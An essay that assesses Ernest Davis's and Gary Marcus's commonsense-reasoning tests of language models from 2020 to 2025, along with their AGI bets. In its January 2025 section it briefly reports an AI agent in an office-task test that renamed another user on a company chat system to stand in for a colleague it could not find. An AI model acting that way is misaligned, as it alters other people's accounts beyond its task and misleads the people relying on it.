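# Ernest Davis on common sense in AI: his tests and predictions scored against later models

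## Davis's argument about common sense and the 2020 tests of GPT-3

Ernest Davis is a professor of computer science at New York University who studies commonsense reasoning, the ability to draw everyday conclusions about objects, space, time and people that most humans find obvious. Part of it is physical reasoning, which concerns how objects, liquids and bodies behave and fit together. For example, people know without testing it that sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, not in the pin. Davis has argued since 1990 that AI systems lack common sense and need it. He made much of the argument with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and in 2022 he helped Marcus compile the criteria for a public bet that artificial general intelligence will not exist in 2029. In August 2020 they published 157 test runs of GPT-3, a large language model (a neural network that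 learns to predict text) from OpenAI.

### The case for explicit common sense

Davis (1990), in *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*, treated common sense as a problem of writing down everyday knowledge in a form that a program can use. The book covers logic and plausible reasoning, then quantities, time, space, physics, minds, plans and goals, and society. Researchers in this tradition state facts as sentences in a formal language and have a program derive what follows. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, surveyed the results of that approach and called the underlying problem central in principle and very difficult.

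The best statement of why common sense matters in AI is Davis and Marcus's survey *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, published in the September 2015 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. It argued that programs for language, vision and robotics relied on substitutes for common sense that failed easily. One example came from Google Translate. German uses different verbs for a person working and a machine working, and the program got both right in "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working". But when Davis and Marcus put a few words between the noun and the verb, as in "The telephone on the desk is working", it swapped the two verbs, because it relied on which words tend to occur near each other.

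They considered some parts of the subject largely solved, such as reasoning about dates. If a program knows that Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, it can infer that Mozart died first, because an earlier birth year plus a shorter life gives an earlier year of death. They thought physical reasoning that involves shapes was much further from being solved. A basketball rolls smoothly in any direction, but an American football does so only with its long axis horizontal, and a program has to reason in three dimensions to work that out.

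In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis recommended building "machines equipped with common sense, cognitive models, and powerful tools for reasoning", a passage they later quoted in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later* (January 2025). A cognitive model here is an internal description of who and what is in a situation and how they are related. Marcus and Davis thought that these three things together could produce deep understanding, and that a machine needs deep understanding before it can reliably foresee the consequences of its own actions.

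One reason to build the knowledge in explicitly is that it can be reused. If an object does not fit into a container, it will not fit into a smaller one, and this is true whether someone is reading a story about packing, planning how to load a van or programming a robot. A system that holds the fact in a general form can use it in any of these tasks, while a system that has picked up a habit from one task may have learned nothing it can use in the next. Marcus and Davis also doubted that simulation of the kind found in video games would be enough. In their view, it works well only when the task is prediction, the physical model and the information about shapes and positions are accurate, and a precise answer is useful. Everyday problems often fail to meet one of these conditions.

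The argument has an empirical weak point, which is that a system that learns from enough text might pick up the general facts without anyone writing them down. Davis had already helped build a test that was supposed to show whether this happens.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), by Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues including Davis and Marcus, defines a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguous pronoun, which readers resolve differently in each. In the standard example, a trophy won't fit into a brown suitcase "because it is too large", and readers take "it" to mean the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase.

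Readers can't solve this puzzle from grammar alone, since both nouns are possible in both versions. They have to know that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small. The pairing also defeats a simple rule such as "pick the nearest noun", which gives the same answer for both sentences and so gets only one right. Because the testers would choose one sentence from each pair at random, such a rule would average 50%, the same as guessing, while people score around 95%.

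The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010, and Davis wrote most of the online collection that summer, working an hour a day and producing about three schemas an hour. He also helped organise the only competition based on the challenge, held at an AI conference in 2016. The preliminary round for the schemas had 60 pronoun problems from existing texts, and the best of the six systems entered scored 58%.

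Language models beat the test three years later. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), printed in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in December 2023, describes how. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, the paper's lead author and then a graduate student, and his colleagues scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences. By November another group had reached 90.1%. The successful method was to take a language model trained on a very large body of text and train it further on similar pronoun puzzles.

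Kocijan and colleagues acknowledged that this was a failed prediction, because the organisers had expected that a machine would need common sense to do well. In the 2015 survey, Davis and Marcus had written of Winograd's original example that "no purely linguistic clue suffices". Either the language models had acquired some of the relevant knowledge from text, or linguistic clues sufficed after all. Kocijan and colleagues chose the second explanation and concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning.

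They had some evidence for that. Other researchers had found that simple word associations gave away the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, a program can match "repaired" with roofs and "removed" with fallen trees without understanding what happened in the storm. In separate experiments, scores dropped significantly when the experimenters changed the training and marked the answers more strictly. The objection was also older than the programs' success, though the organisers could still be criticised for discounting their test only after programs beat it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding.

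The paper recommended that future tests use looser tasks, such as giving free-form answers to free-form questions, even though these are harder to mark. Davis and Marcus had tried something close to this on GPT-3 in 2020.

### How the 2020 tests worked

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and the model received extensive press coverage. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in *MIT Technology Review* on August 22, Marcus and Davis (2020) asked whether it was an important step towards artificial general intelligence. OpenAI had not given them research access despite repeated requests, so a colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the experiments for them. Alongside the article, they published the full list of experiments online as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. The comments on individual runs are not signed separately, so they are attributed here to both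 Marcus and Davis.

Each test consisted of a prompt, usually the beginning of a little story, and GPT-3's continuation. Almost every prompt was run once at each of two sampling settings. A language model gives each candidate for the next piece of text a score *z*, and picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At the first setting, temperature 0, the model always picks the candidate with the highest score, so the output is the same every time. The second setting was the one Summers-Stay preferred. It used a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness; a cut-off (top_p 0.9) that drops the least likely candidates; and a penalty of 0.5 on repeating words. A second try at that setting could have produced a different continuation, and the list generally has one try per prompt.

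Marcus and Davis marked a continuation "success" if it was reasonable, "failure" if it was clearly unreasonable, and "flawed" if it was nearly right, or barely possible but plainly not the best. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed continuations. Davis and Marcus returned to the tests in June 2022 and noted in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that the 157 runs covered only about 80 distinct examples. The results under each heading in the list were as follows.

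| Kind of reasoning | Runs | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Physical | 43 | 17 | 22 | 4 |
| Temporal | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Spatial | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Perception | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Psychological | 22 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Social | 30 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Tracking individuals | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 157 | 71 | 70 | 16 |

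The sampling setting affected GPT-3's success rate more than the subject of the prompts did. At temperature 0, GPT-3 had 48 successes, 29 failures and 5 flawed continuations, a success rate of 59%. At Summers-Stay's setting, with nearly the same prompts, it had 23 successes, 41 failures and 11 flawed continuations, a success rate of 31%. Some of the extra failures began correctly. In one story, where a sack of potatoes sits on top of the flour, GPT-3 correctly had the baker move the potatoes but then added that someone had stolen the butter, and Marcus and Davis marked the continuation a failure.

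### Grape juice, a dining table and wet flour

In the most famous prompt, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks all right. You have a bad cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. At temperature 0, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis commented that GPT-3 seemed to treat grape juice as a poison, although the web has many cranberry-grape recipes and a well-known company sells the mixture in bottles. The prompt was run four times because the first version had a word missing, and all four continuations failed.

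The list also includes the same story with other substances added to the drink, and these versions are more informative than the grape juice one alone. With bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, GPT-3 at temperature 0 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital, and Marcus and Davis counted three successes. But GPT-3 also had the drinker die after adding grape juice, so it may not have been responding to the bleach at all. At the other setting, the drink with bleach "tastes OK", while the one with grape juice made the drinker very sick a few days later. Together, the runs suggest that the ominous story shaped the ending more than the substance did, which makes the three successes weaker evidence of common sense than they look.

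In the second prompt, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 had to complete a sentence about how to get the table through. At temperature 0, its answer was to remove the door, then cut the door in half with a table saw and take off the top half. Marcus and Davis comment that one would tip the table on its side or take off its legs. They add that if the door had to be removed, one would take it off its hinges, and that removing only the top half would be pointless. They also point out that a table saw is fixed into a workbench, so it could not cut a standing door. At Summers-Stay's setting, GPT-3's answer was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

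The flour prompt did not appear in the article. In it, you need flour for bread and find that the sack in your garage got soaked in last night's rain. At both settings GPT-3 had you dry the flour, once on a table with a fan and once on a tarp in the sun. Both answers were failures, since soaked flour has to be thrown out. This is a much less silly mistake than the sawn door. It makes sense to dry most wet things, and GPT-3 missed a fact about flour and water that anyone who has baked knows.

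### The limits Marcus and Davis stated

In the introduction to the list, Marcus and Davis explain that they wrote the items to be hard for the technology of the time. They first tried the items on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and threw out every item to which the game gave a reasonable answer, without recording how many. They left in near-duplicates, some of which were reruns after a typing error. For these reasons they called their totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged anyone from using the list to measure progress.

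They were right about the totals. The 70 failures in 157 runs can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary text, because nobody knows how many prompts they discarded. Every prompt they kept had already produced a bad answer in the game, yet GPT-3 gave a reasonable continuation in 45% of the runs, so one bad answer to a prompt was evidently a poor guide to the next.

Marking also required judgement. In one story, four campers with a leaking tent scare off a bear, and GPT-3 had to say, in effect, what problem remained. In all four runs it named the leak or the water coming in, then added an empty remark about the story or the book. Two runs counted as successes, one as flawed and one as a failure. Small typing errors also affected results. GPT-3 got a jury-selection calculation wrong when the prompt ended in a stray space, but got it right without the space.

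The article printed six examples, all failures, and linked to the full list. GPT-3 had succeeded on two of the six prompts at the other setting. One was the dining table prompt, and the other was a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, which in the printed version ended in nonsense about a cremation company.

### From the failures to a general conclusion

None of this changes the fact that GPT-3 wrote these things, and that some of them are mistakes no sane adult would make. A handful of cases is enough reason not to take its advice on mixing drinks or moving furniture.

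Marcus and Davis went much further in the article, claiming that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more" and never infers anything about the world. They said "You are now dead" turned up because such phrases often follow sentences about being thirsty and unable to smell. That is plausible and fits the bleach runs, but they gave no count of how often such phrases do follow. Their claim that GPT-3 *never* infers anything must also fit its successes. In one long prompt, a hotel keeper explains that if you reach Gloucester, the town with the huge stone Masonic lodge, you have gone too far. Later you look up and see a granite building with a Masons' sign. GPT-3 concluded that you were in Gloucester and had gone too far, which Marcus and Davis called one of its more impressive successes. The key words were all in the prompt, so matching may explain the answer, but GPT-3 at least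 appears to have inferred something here.

Critics at the time also objected that GPT-3 was continuing text, not answering questions. In one prompt, which Marcus had earlier used on the previous model, GPT-2, the narrator has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not picked them up. The prompt ends "Where are my clothes?" and GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis marked this as evasion, but in a novel or a diary, a question is often followed by more musing from the same person. The same objection applies to the grape juice story. A writer who mentions absentmindedness, and then a cold that prevents sniffing, is normally preparing the reader for something bad, so a good predictor of stories should expect harm. Summers-Stay's description, which the article quotes, tends to support this objection. He compared GPT-3 to a dedicated improv actor who never breaks character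 and knows the world only from books.

If that is right, a failure is little evidence of what the model could do with a better prompt. A blog post from that July, *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), said that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) supported this view by arguing that a few sample translations in a prompt cannot teach anyone French, so when they help, they must be showing GPT-3 which task to perform with knowledge it already has.

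Marcus and Davis anticipated this objection. They reported that GPT-3 answered the grape juice question correctly when the prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and offered two answers, "dangerous" and "safe". They replied that you cannot know in advance which wording will work. I think this fully answers the objection for anyone who wants to rely on the system.

It is weaker evidence that the knowledge was missing, though a correct answer to the reworded prompt does not show that GPT-3 had the knowledge, since a guess between two options is right half the time.

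Marcus and Davis expected more training data to produce more fluent language but not trustworthy intelligence. They wrote that GPT-2 had the same weaknesses and that a hundred times more input had helped "only a bit". The education writer Stephen Downes read the same examples and disagreed. He thought the errors were linguistic ones that happened to correspond to factual errors, and that the remedy was another order of magnitude of data.

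## How later models did on the same kinds of question, 2022 to 2026

By 2022 OpenAI had opened a newer version of GPT-3 to the public. In June of that year the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, gave it the six prompts from "GPT-3, Bloviator" that the model had failed in 2020, and scored it 4.5 out of 6. He gave full marks to four continuations, in which the drinker took a sip to see whether grape juice spoiled the taste of cranberry, the legs came off the dining table, the clothes were at the dry cleaner's, and the cigarette left ash in the lemonade. He gave half a mark for a story about a lawyer who goes to court in a bathing suit, because the continuation described this as improper but suggested that the court might excuse it. He gave nothing for a garbled conversation about buying someone a top.

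Alexander thought this was part of a cycle. Marcus shows that a model fails at something trivial and concludes that the task needs real understanding. Then a bigger model of the same kind succeeds, and Marcus moves on to slightly harder tasks. Alexander thought this showed that lists of mistakes were poor evidence for the limits of language models, though he didn't think it proved Marcus wrong about those limits.

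### The rerun of June 2022

Davis and Marcus answered by rerunning their whole list without the accidental repeats, testing each of the 80 examples once at temperature 0.7. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed continuations. The success rate rose from 45% in 2020 to 50%, which they called "only a slight improvement".

A difference that small could easily be chance. The standard error of the difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured over *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs, is the square root of *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂. For 71 successes in 157 runs and 40 in 80, that is 6.9 percentage points, so the rise of about 5 points has a 95% interval from roughly −9 to +18. The real uncertainty is larger because the formula doesn't account for the near-duplicates in the list.

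The 45% covers both of the 2020 sampling settings. A fairer comparison uses only the 75 runs at temperature 0.7, in which GPT-3 succeeded 31% of the time. The newer model's 50% is 19 points higher, with an interval from about 4 to 34. Summers-Stay's other settings may have differed from those of 2022, and the near-duplicates make this interval too narrow as well. But the newer model probably improved by more than the rise from 45% to 50% suggests.

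Davis and Marcus marked strictly. In one prompt, a restaurant forgets to bring a spoon for your tomato soup. The model's answer was to ask the waiter for a spoon or, if there were none, for a fork or a straw, and they marked it a failure because of the fork. They also acknowledged that bizarre answers had become much rarer. In the prompt where the flour gets soaked in the garage, for example, the model's answer was now to go to the store for more.

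Other answers got worse. In 2020, GPT-3 had correctly completed "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join" with seven frogs. In 2022 the model's answer was 5. It also failed the story of the hotel keeper's directions, which had been one of GPT-3's best results in 2020. The walker was in Gloucester, already too far north, and the model's answer was to continue north.

Alexander could not have found either of these, because he tested only prompts that GPT-3 had failed. Davis and Marcus made this objection themselves, and it is correct, because a test made up only of old failures can show improvement but not decline. GPT-3 had also already succeeded on the dining table and lemonade prompts in 2020 at its other setting, so two of Alexander's four correct answers could have come from a second try with GPT-3.

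Davis and Marcus's list included only prompts that a game running on GPT-3 got wrong, so the 50%, like the 45%, is a poor measure of overall ability. This filter also made the list especially hard for the model behind the game, which gives any later model a small advantage.

### The bet that Alexander declined

Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the specific examples mattered less than the general problem that language models had no model of the world. He pointed out that much of the work Alexander attributed to him was joint work with Davis. He then offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and if it was basically the same design with more data, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

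Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he disagreed about what such failures showed. Marcus accepted that each GPT solved more problems than the one before, and could not name a kind of problem that no future GPT would solve, so Alexander saw no reason to expect the improvement to stop short of human level. He also doubted that a silly answer proves the absence of a world model. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and nobody concludes from a child's mistakes that she lacks some part of the brain. This was only one child, but the argument doesn't depend on her score. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps fewer than a ten-year-old.

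In 2022 Davis still found it very easy to make the models fail. People had just discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's reasoning, and Marcus asked Davis to look into it. According to Marcus, Davis got a failure on his first try. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that the cow had to be buried and a new cow born, which takes nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

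Davis says he chose these examples partly because GPT-3 failed on them, and one of the variants supports Alexander's side. When Davis asked whether the cow would *ever* be alive again, GPT-3 answered no. Asking when the cow will be alive again presupposes that it will be, and GPT-3's answer followed that premise, so the mistake may have had more to do with the wording of the question than with a lack of information about cows.

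There was a similar argument about images. Marcus, Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had tried 14 prompts on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 that spring. The early version confused the relations and properties of objects, as Marcus and Davis (2024) recalled in *Don't Ride This Bike!*. Alexander bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an image model would get at least three of five complicated scenes right, given ten attempts at each. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the best model scored 0 out of 5 at the start and ChatGPT-4o scored 5 out of 5 at the end, and the agreed judge ruled for Alexander.

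### GPT-4 on counting, coins and eclipses

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In May, Davis tried a few simple questions on Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that ran on it. It counted 16 words in a 17-word sentence, and said the second letter of the sixth word, "but", was "h". When he asked how many marbles four friends had in total, it correctly listed 5, 2, 3 and 2, but added them up to 11 instead of 12.

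In *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Davis used these cases to explain why school word problems are hard for machines. In one example, George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George gives Harriet exactly 31 cents, and she gives him back half her pennies. The arithmetic is easy, but the solver has to know that a coin George gives away is no longer his, and that he can make 31 cents only with a quarter and six pennies. Harriet then has ten pennies and returns five, which leaves George with 66 cents.

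In another example, a cylinder 8 cm across holds 200 cubic centimetres of water, and you put in a solid rock cube 4 cm on a side. Rock and water cannot occupy the same space, so the level rises. If the water covers the cube, the two together fill 264 cubic centimetres, and dividing by the area of the base gives a depth of about 5.25 cm. That is more than 4 cm, so the cube is under water. Davis wrote that as of December 2023 no AI system could reliably solve problems like these two. But after decades of writing commonsense knowledge down by hand, he also conceded that language models were unquestionably the most powerful and general technology for commonsense reasoning that the public could use.

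He drew a methodological warning from the marbles: an AI that does well on one class of problems may still fail on a class that looks easier to people. The larger test he ran that summer supports this. Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, tested GPT-4 on 105 new problems in mathematics and science, using two add-ons. One sent questions to the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, and the other let GPT-4 write and run programs. Aaronson, who was on leave at OpenAI and excited about the technology, called the project an "adversarial collaboration" in his *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*.

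Davis and Aaronson wrote all the problems and answers before doing any testing. Davis wrote 32 "arbitrary numerical" problems, mostly elementary science with awkward geometry, and 53 "calculation-free" problems that a person with a map or an encyclopedia could answer without written calculation. Aaronson wrote 20 "motivated numerical" problems, which he meant to be interesting in themselves. In September 2024, Davis gave the same 105 problems to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model (*Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis 2024).

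| Problems | Number | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, 2023 | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |
| All | 105 | 53.25 | 58 | 90 |

Davis and Aaronson called their absolute scores meaningless because the choice of problems was arbitrary. Random guessing would have scored 22.6 on the calculation-free set, and GPT-4 did not do much better. For example, it failed a question in which Joe says that he and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. With both add-ons, GPT-4 answered that this could not be true, but it could, because the lake is long and they may live near different parts of the shore. But GPT-4 correctly calculated the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones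 has an inverse in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

Marcus would probably have won his bet about GPT-4. In May, Davis found counting errors with three questions. GPT-4 also made many spatial reasoning errors on the summer's problems, though those tests took weeks and covered more than common sense.

### The far side of the Moon

Eight of the calculation-free questions are about an astronaut on the Moon during an eclipse. The astronaut is either in the Sea of Tranquility, which faces the Earth, or on the far side. The eclipse is lunar or solar, and the astronaut looks towards the Earth or the Sun. Each question has eight possible answers. Davis says he first proposed a question of this kind in 2014, and he tried some on GPT-3 in 2022. In GPT-3's answer about an astronaut on the far side, she looked towards the Earth and saw it. The far side always faces away from the Earth, so the Moon would block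 her view.

GPT-4 got two of the eight right with Wolfram Alpha and three with Code Interpreter. In 2024 o1-preview got all four Sea of Tranquility questions right, then gave the same four answers for the far side, where they are all wrong. This failure is much more informative than "You are now dead", because the model correctly worked out the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, which is the part people find confusing, but left out the fact that one cannot see through the Moon.

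The example also counts against Alexander's claim that the next model fixes each flaw within a year or two. This question had been in print for a decade, and three successive OpenAI models failed some form of it.

The pendulum problem is weaker evidence. The task is to find where the bob lands if someone cuts the cord after the bob has passed its lowest point and is swinging up the other side. According to Davis, o1-preview did this nearly correctly but had the bob moving downwards when the cord was cut. He did not include the problem in his list of wrong answers. In another problem, o1-preview had one positively charged nucleus accelerate towards another, when the two should repel each other.

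Davis judged o1-preview comparable on these problems to a strong mathematics or physics student with Wikipedia and a calculator. Two details make the score of 90 less reliable. The problems and answers had been online for a year, although he doubted that this mattered much. He also ran only three of the twelve questions on whether three cities are in clockwise or anticlockwise order. The model used a method that worked, looking up the coordinates and applying a formula for the signed area of a triangle, so he credited it with the other nine.

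People answer these questions by picturing a map instead of using a formula. The formula treats the Earth as a flat sheet cut along the 180° line of longitude. Davis pointed out that it should therefore fail for a trip that crosses the cut, such as San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth, but he did not test this.

### The January 2025 essay

In their essay on seventy years of common sense in AI, Marcus and Davis conceded that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but maintained that they still had no robust understanding of the world. They argued that developers could fix any single example, but that new ones kept appearing because nobody had found a general solution. Their evidence included the problems about the far side of the Moon, the pendulum and the nuclei. They attributed these results to "GPT-4o-preview", but Davis's report shows that the model was o1-preview. They also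 presented the error in the pendulum problem as very basic, without mentioning that the rest of the solution was nearly right.

It is hard to say what would refute the claim that examples of failure keep appearing, because a determined examiner can always find mistakes, even in people. The claim is informative only if it includes how hard the examiner has to look, but the essay gives neither a failure rate nor a comparison with people.

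Marcus and Davis also argued against two other routes to common sense, one of which was physical simulation of the kind that video games use. They repeated their older objections and added that simulation had been valuable in engineering and film but much less so for commonsense reasoning. A household robot, for instance, often has to act without a full description of what is in front of it.

OpenAI claimed that its video generator Sora understood reality, and the investor Marc Andreessen said it might basically have solved the fundamental challenge of robotics. Marcus and Davis replied that Sora produces a stream of images, whereas a game engine tracks separate objects with definite properties, and they compared Sora's videos to collages. They cited examples collected by the writer Colin Fraser, in which Sora struggled to show a person blowing out a candle or tearing a sheet of paper in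 half and dropping the pieces.

Those examples show that Sora was unreliable when it reached the public in December 2024. The argument about image streams is less convincing, because a program that outputs only images might still track objects internally, as a program that outputs only words might.

They also predicted that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would not work well until there was major progress in common sense. They cited a test of 175 simulated office tasks, of which the best model completed 24%. One agent could not find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match. The prediction would be hard to score even with good data on agents, because if they worked well, anyone could say that their common sense must have improved.

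### Harder to break

Six months later Davis had to work much harder to find mistakes. In *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, Davis (2025) tested three versions of ChatGPT on mathematics that a good second-year student could manage. He tried to make the problems unusual and described himself as a notorious AI sceptic who had done his level best to confuse the models. The best of the three, o4-mini-high with web search, scored about 83%. In 2022 one question about a cow had been enough to find a mistake, but Davis concluded that it would now be "laborious" to assemble a large and varied collection of problems of this kind that the model got wrong.

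He also noted that most of the errors were ones a person might plausibly make. One of them had also appeared in the 2023 test. A satellite passes directly above a place at 40° north, and the problem is to work out when it will next cross the plane that contains the circle of latitude 40° north. That plane cuts through the Earth parallel to the equator, so a satellite directly above the circle is already well north of the plane. As in the Moon example, the difficulty is picturing the scene. GPT-4 failed on this problem with both add-ons in 2023. In 2024 o1-preview confused passing above the circle with crossing the plane, and all three versions did the same in 2025.

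Image generation also improved. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), Davis gave ChatGPT-4o three tries at each of 17 prompts he had used in November 2024. It failed on 4 of them, down from 11 in 2024. It could draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge. It could not draw a bicycle without wheels, because it never got the chain right, and on a new prompt it could not show both pedals in their proper positions.

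None of these tests repeats the 2020 prompts. As of May 2026, Davis's list of his tests, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, had no rerun of those prompts after June 2022, and its newest entries were the two from July 2025. His list of articles, *Writings for a general audience*, had nothing from 2026 as of that February. His published work therefore doesn't show how a current model would do on the grape juice, sawn door or frog prompts.

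A good score on the 2020 prompts would also be hard to interpret, because they have been online for six years. Marcus argued in a 2025 comment on Astral Codex Ten that companies can train on publicly known examples, which makes them a poor test of general ability. Alexander partly addressed this problem in 2022 by checking each of Marcus's older GPT-2 prompts against a similar one of his own. A better test would use new prompts, without first discarding those a model gets right, and would give them to people as well as models.

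Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that current benchmarks are heavily skewed towards abilities that AI has already mastered and leave social and commonsense reasoning largely unmeasured. They explain that some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so a model that learns from records of behaviour gets little training in them. Davis had made a similar observation, that common sense goes unstated because everyone has it. If they are right about the benchmarks, neither high scores on other abilities nor the lack of scores on common sense can establish whether the problem remains.

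In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single general factor, meaning that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Yet they report that models still struggle with tasks that are trivial for people. To investigate, they adapted tests that psychologists use on patients, including one in which the test-taker completes abstract patterns and another in which the test-taker must remember which places they have already searched. The second is closer to Davis's concerns, since keeping track of where things are is part of everyday spatial reasoning, but neither test involves ordinary objects such as wet flour or a table that won't fit through a door.

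## The 2022 bet: its terms, and the criteria on films, novels and cooking

None of Davis's tests had a pass mark, so it was never clear what a model would have to do to prove him wrong. The criteria he and Marcus drafted in 2022 are more useful here because they describe tasks that AI either can or can't do by a certain year.

### How the bet arose

On May 30, 2022, Elon Musk told Jack Dorsey that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would most likely exist by 2029. The next day, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Marcus defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. People could argue about that definition for years, so he added five predictions of specific things AI would still be unable to do in 2029.

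The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa soon matched the stake, and others brought the pool to $500,000. On June 3, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, urged Musk to take the bet or admit that his predictions were off-the-cuff hunches. Musk did not take the bet or contact Marcus to agree on ground rules, as Marcus had asked, so the bet has no judge and no agreed reading of the criteria.

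Wadhwa and Marcus credit Davis with helping to compile the criteria, which Marcus adapted from something he and Davis had just written for a person working with Metaculus, a forecasting website. But Marcus alone signed the letter, wrote the predictions and put up his money. The film criterion goes back to a "comprehension challenge" that Marcus proposed in *The New Yorker* in 2014. If AI meets all five criteria in time, Marcus will have been wrong about the date, and Davis will have helped write a test that AI passed, as he did with the Winograd schemas.

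Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

1. watch a film and give an accurate account of what is going on, including who the characters are and what their conflicts and motivations are;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations, going beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together;
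5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

He ordered them from easiest to hardest for people. Anyone betting against him wins if AI succeeds at three or more of the five in 2029. In June 2024 he added that a single system must do all three, since three separate systems would not be general. That still leaves AI a way to win without a robot that can cook, because four of the tasks need no body and one large model could plausibly attempt all four.

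### What the wording requires

Each criterion gets one of four scores. It is met if AI has done the task reliably and as worded, partly met if AI has done some of it, not met if serious attempts have failed, and untested if there is no attempt at the task as worded to judge. Any score given before 2029 is provisional.

Much depends on how the judge interprets single words in the criteria, such as "reliably". Suppose a system answers each question about a novel correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that it answers *n* questions without a mistake is *p*ⁿ. For twenty questions, that is about 12% if *p* is 0.90 and 82% if *p* is 0.99. A system with an excellent test score may therefore still get something wrong in most long conversations about a book.

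Marcus's definition requires only reliability comparable to people's, and people make mistakes too. The sensible reading is that AI passes if it makes about as few mistakes as a careful reader or viewer. Judging that requires human scores, which some of the best tests don't have.

"Arbitrary" means that the developer can't pick the kitchen, though it can't mean that someone has to try every kitchen in the world. A robot that has practised for months in one room has shown very little. "Competent" is a lower standard than it might seem, since many competent cooks could not work in a restaurant.

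### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus eventually found someone to bet with: Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024. On December 30, 2024, they announced a bet on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

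On ordinary betting terms, someone who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 must be right 91% of the time to break even. But in January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

The new bet kept four of the five criteria from 2022. Marcus and Brundage dropped cooking because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They left the code task unchanged. They later relaxed the proof task after a discussion between Davis, whom they credit with framing it, and the mathematician Daniel Litt.

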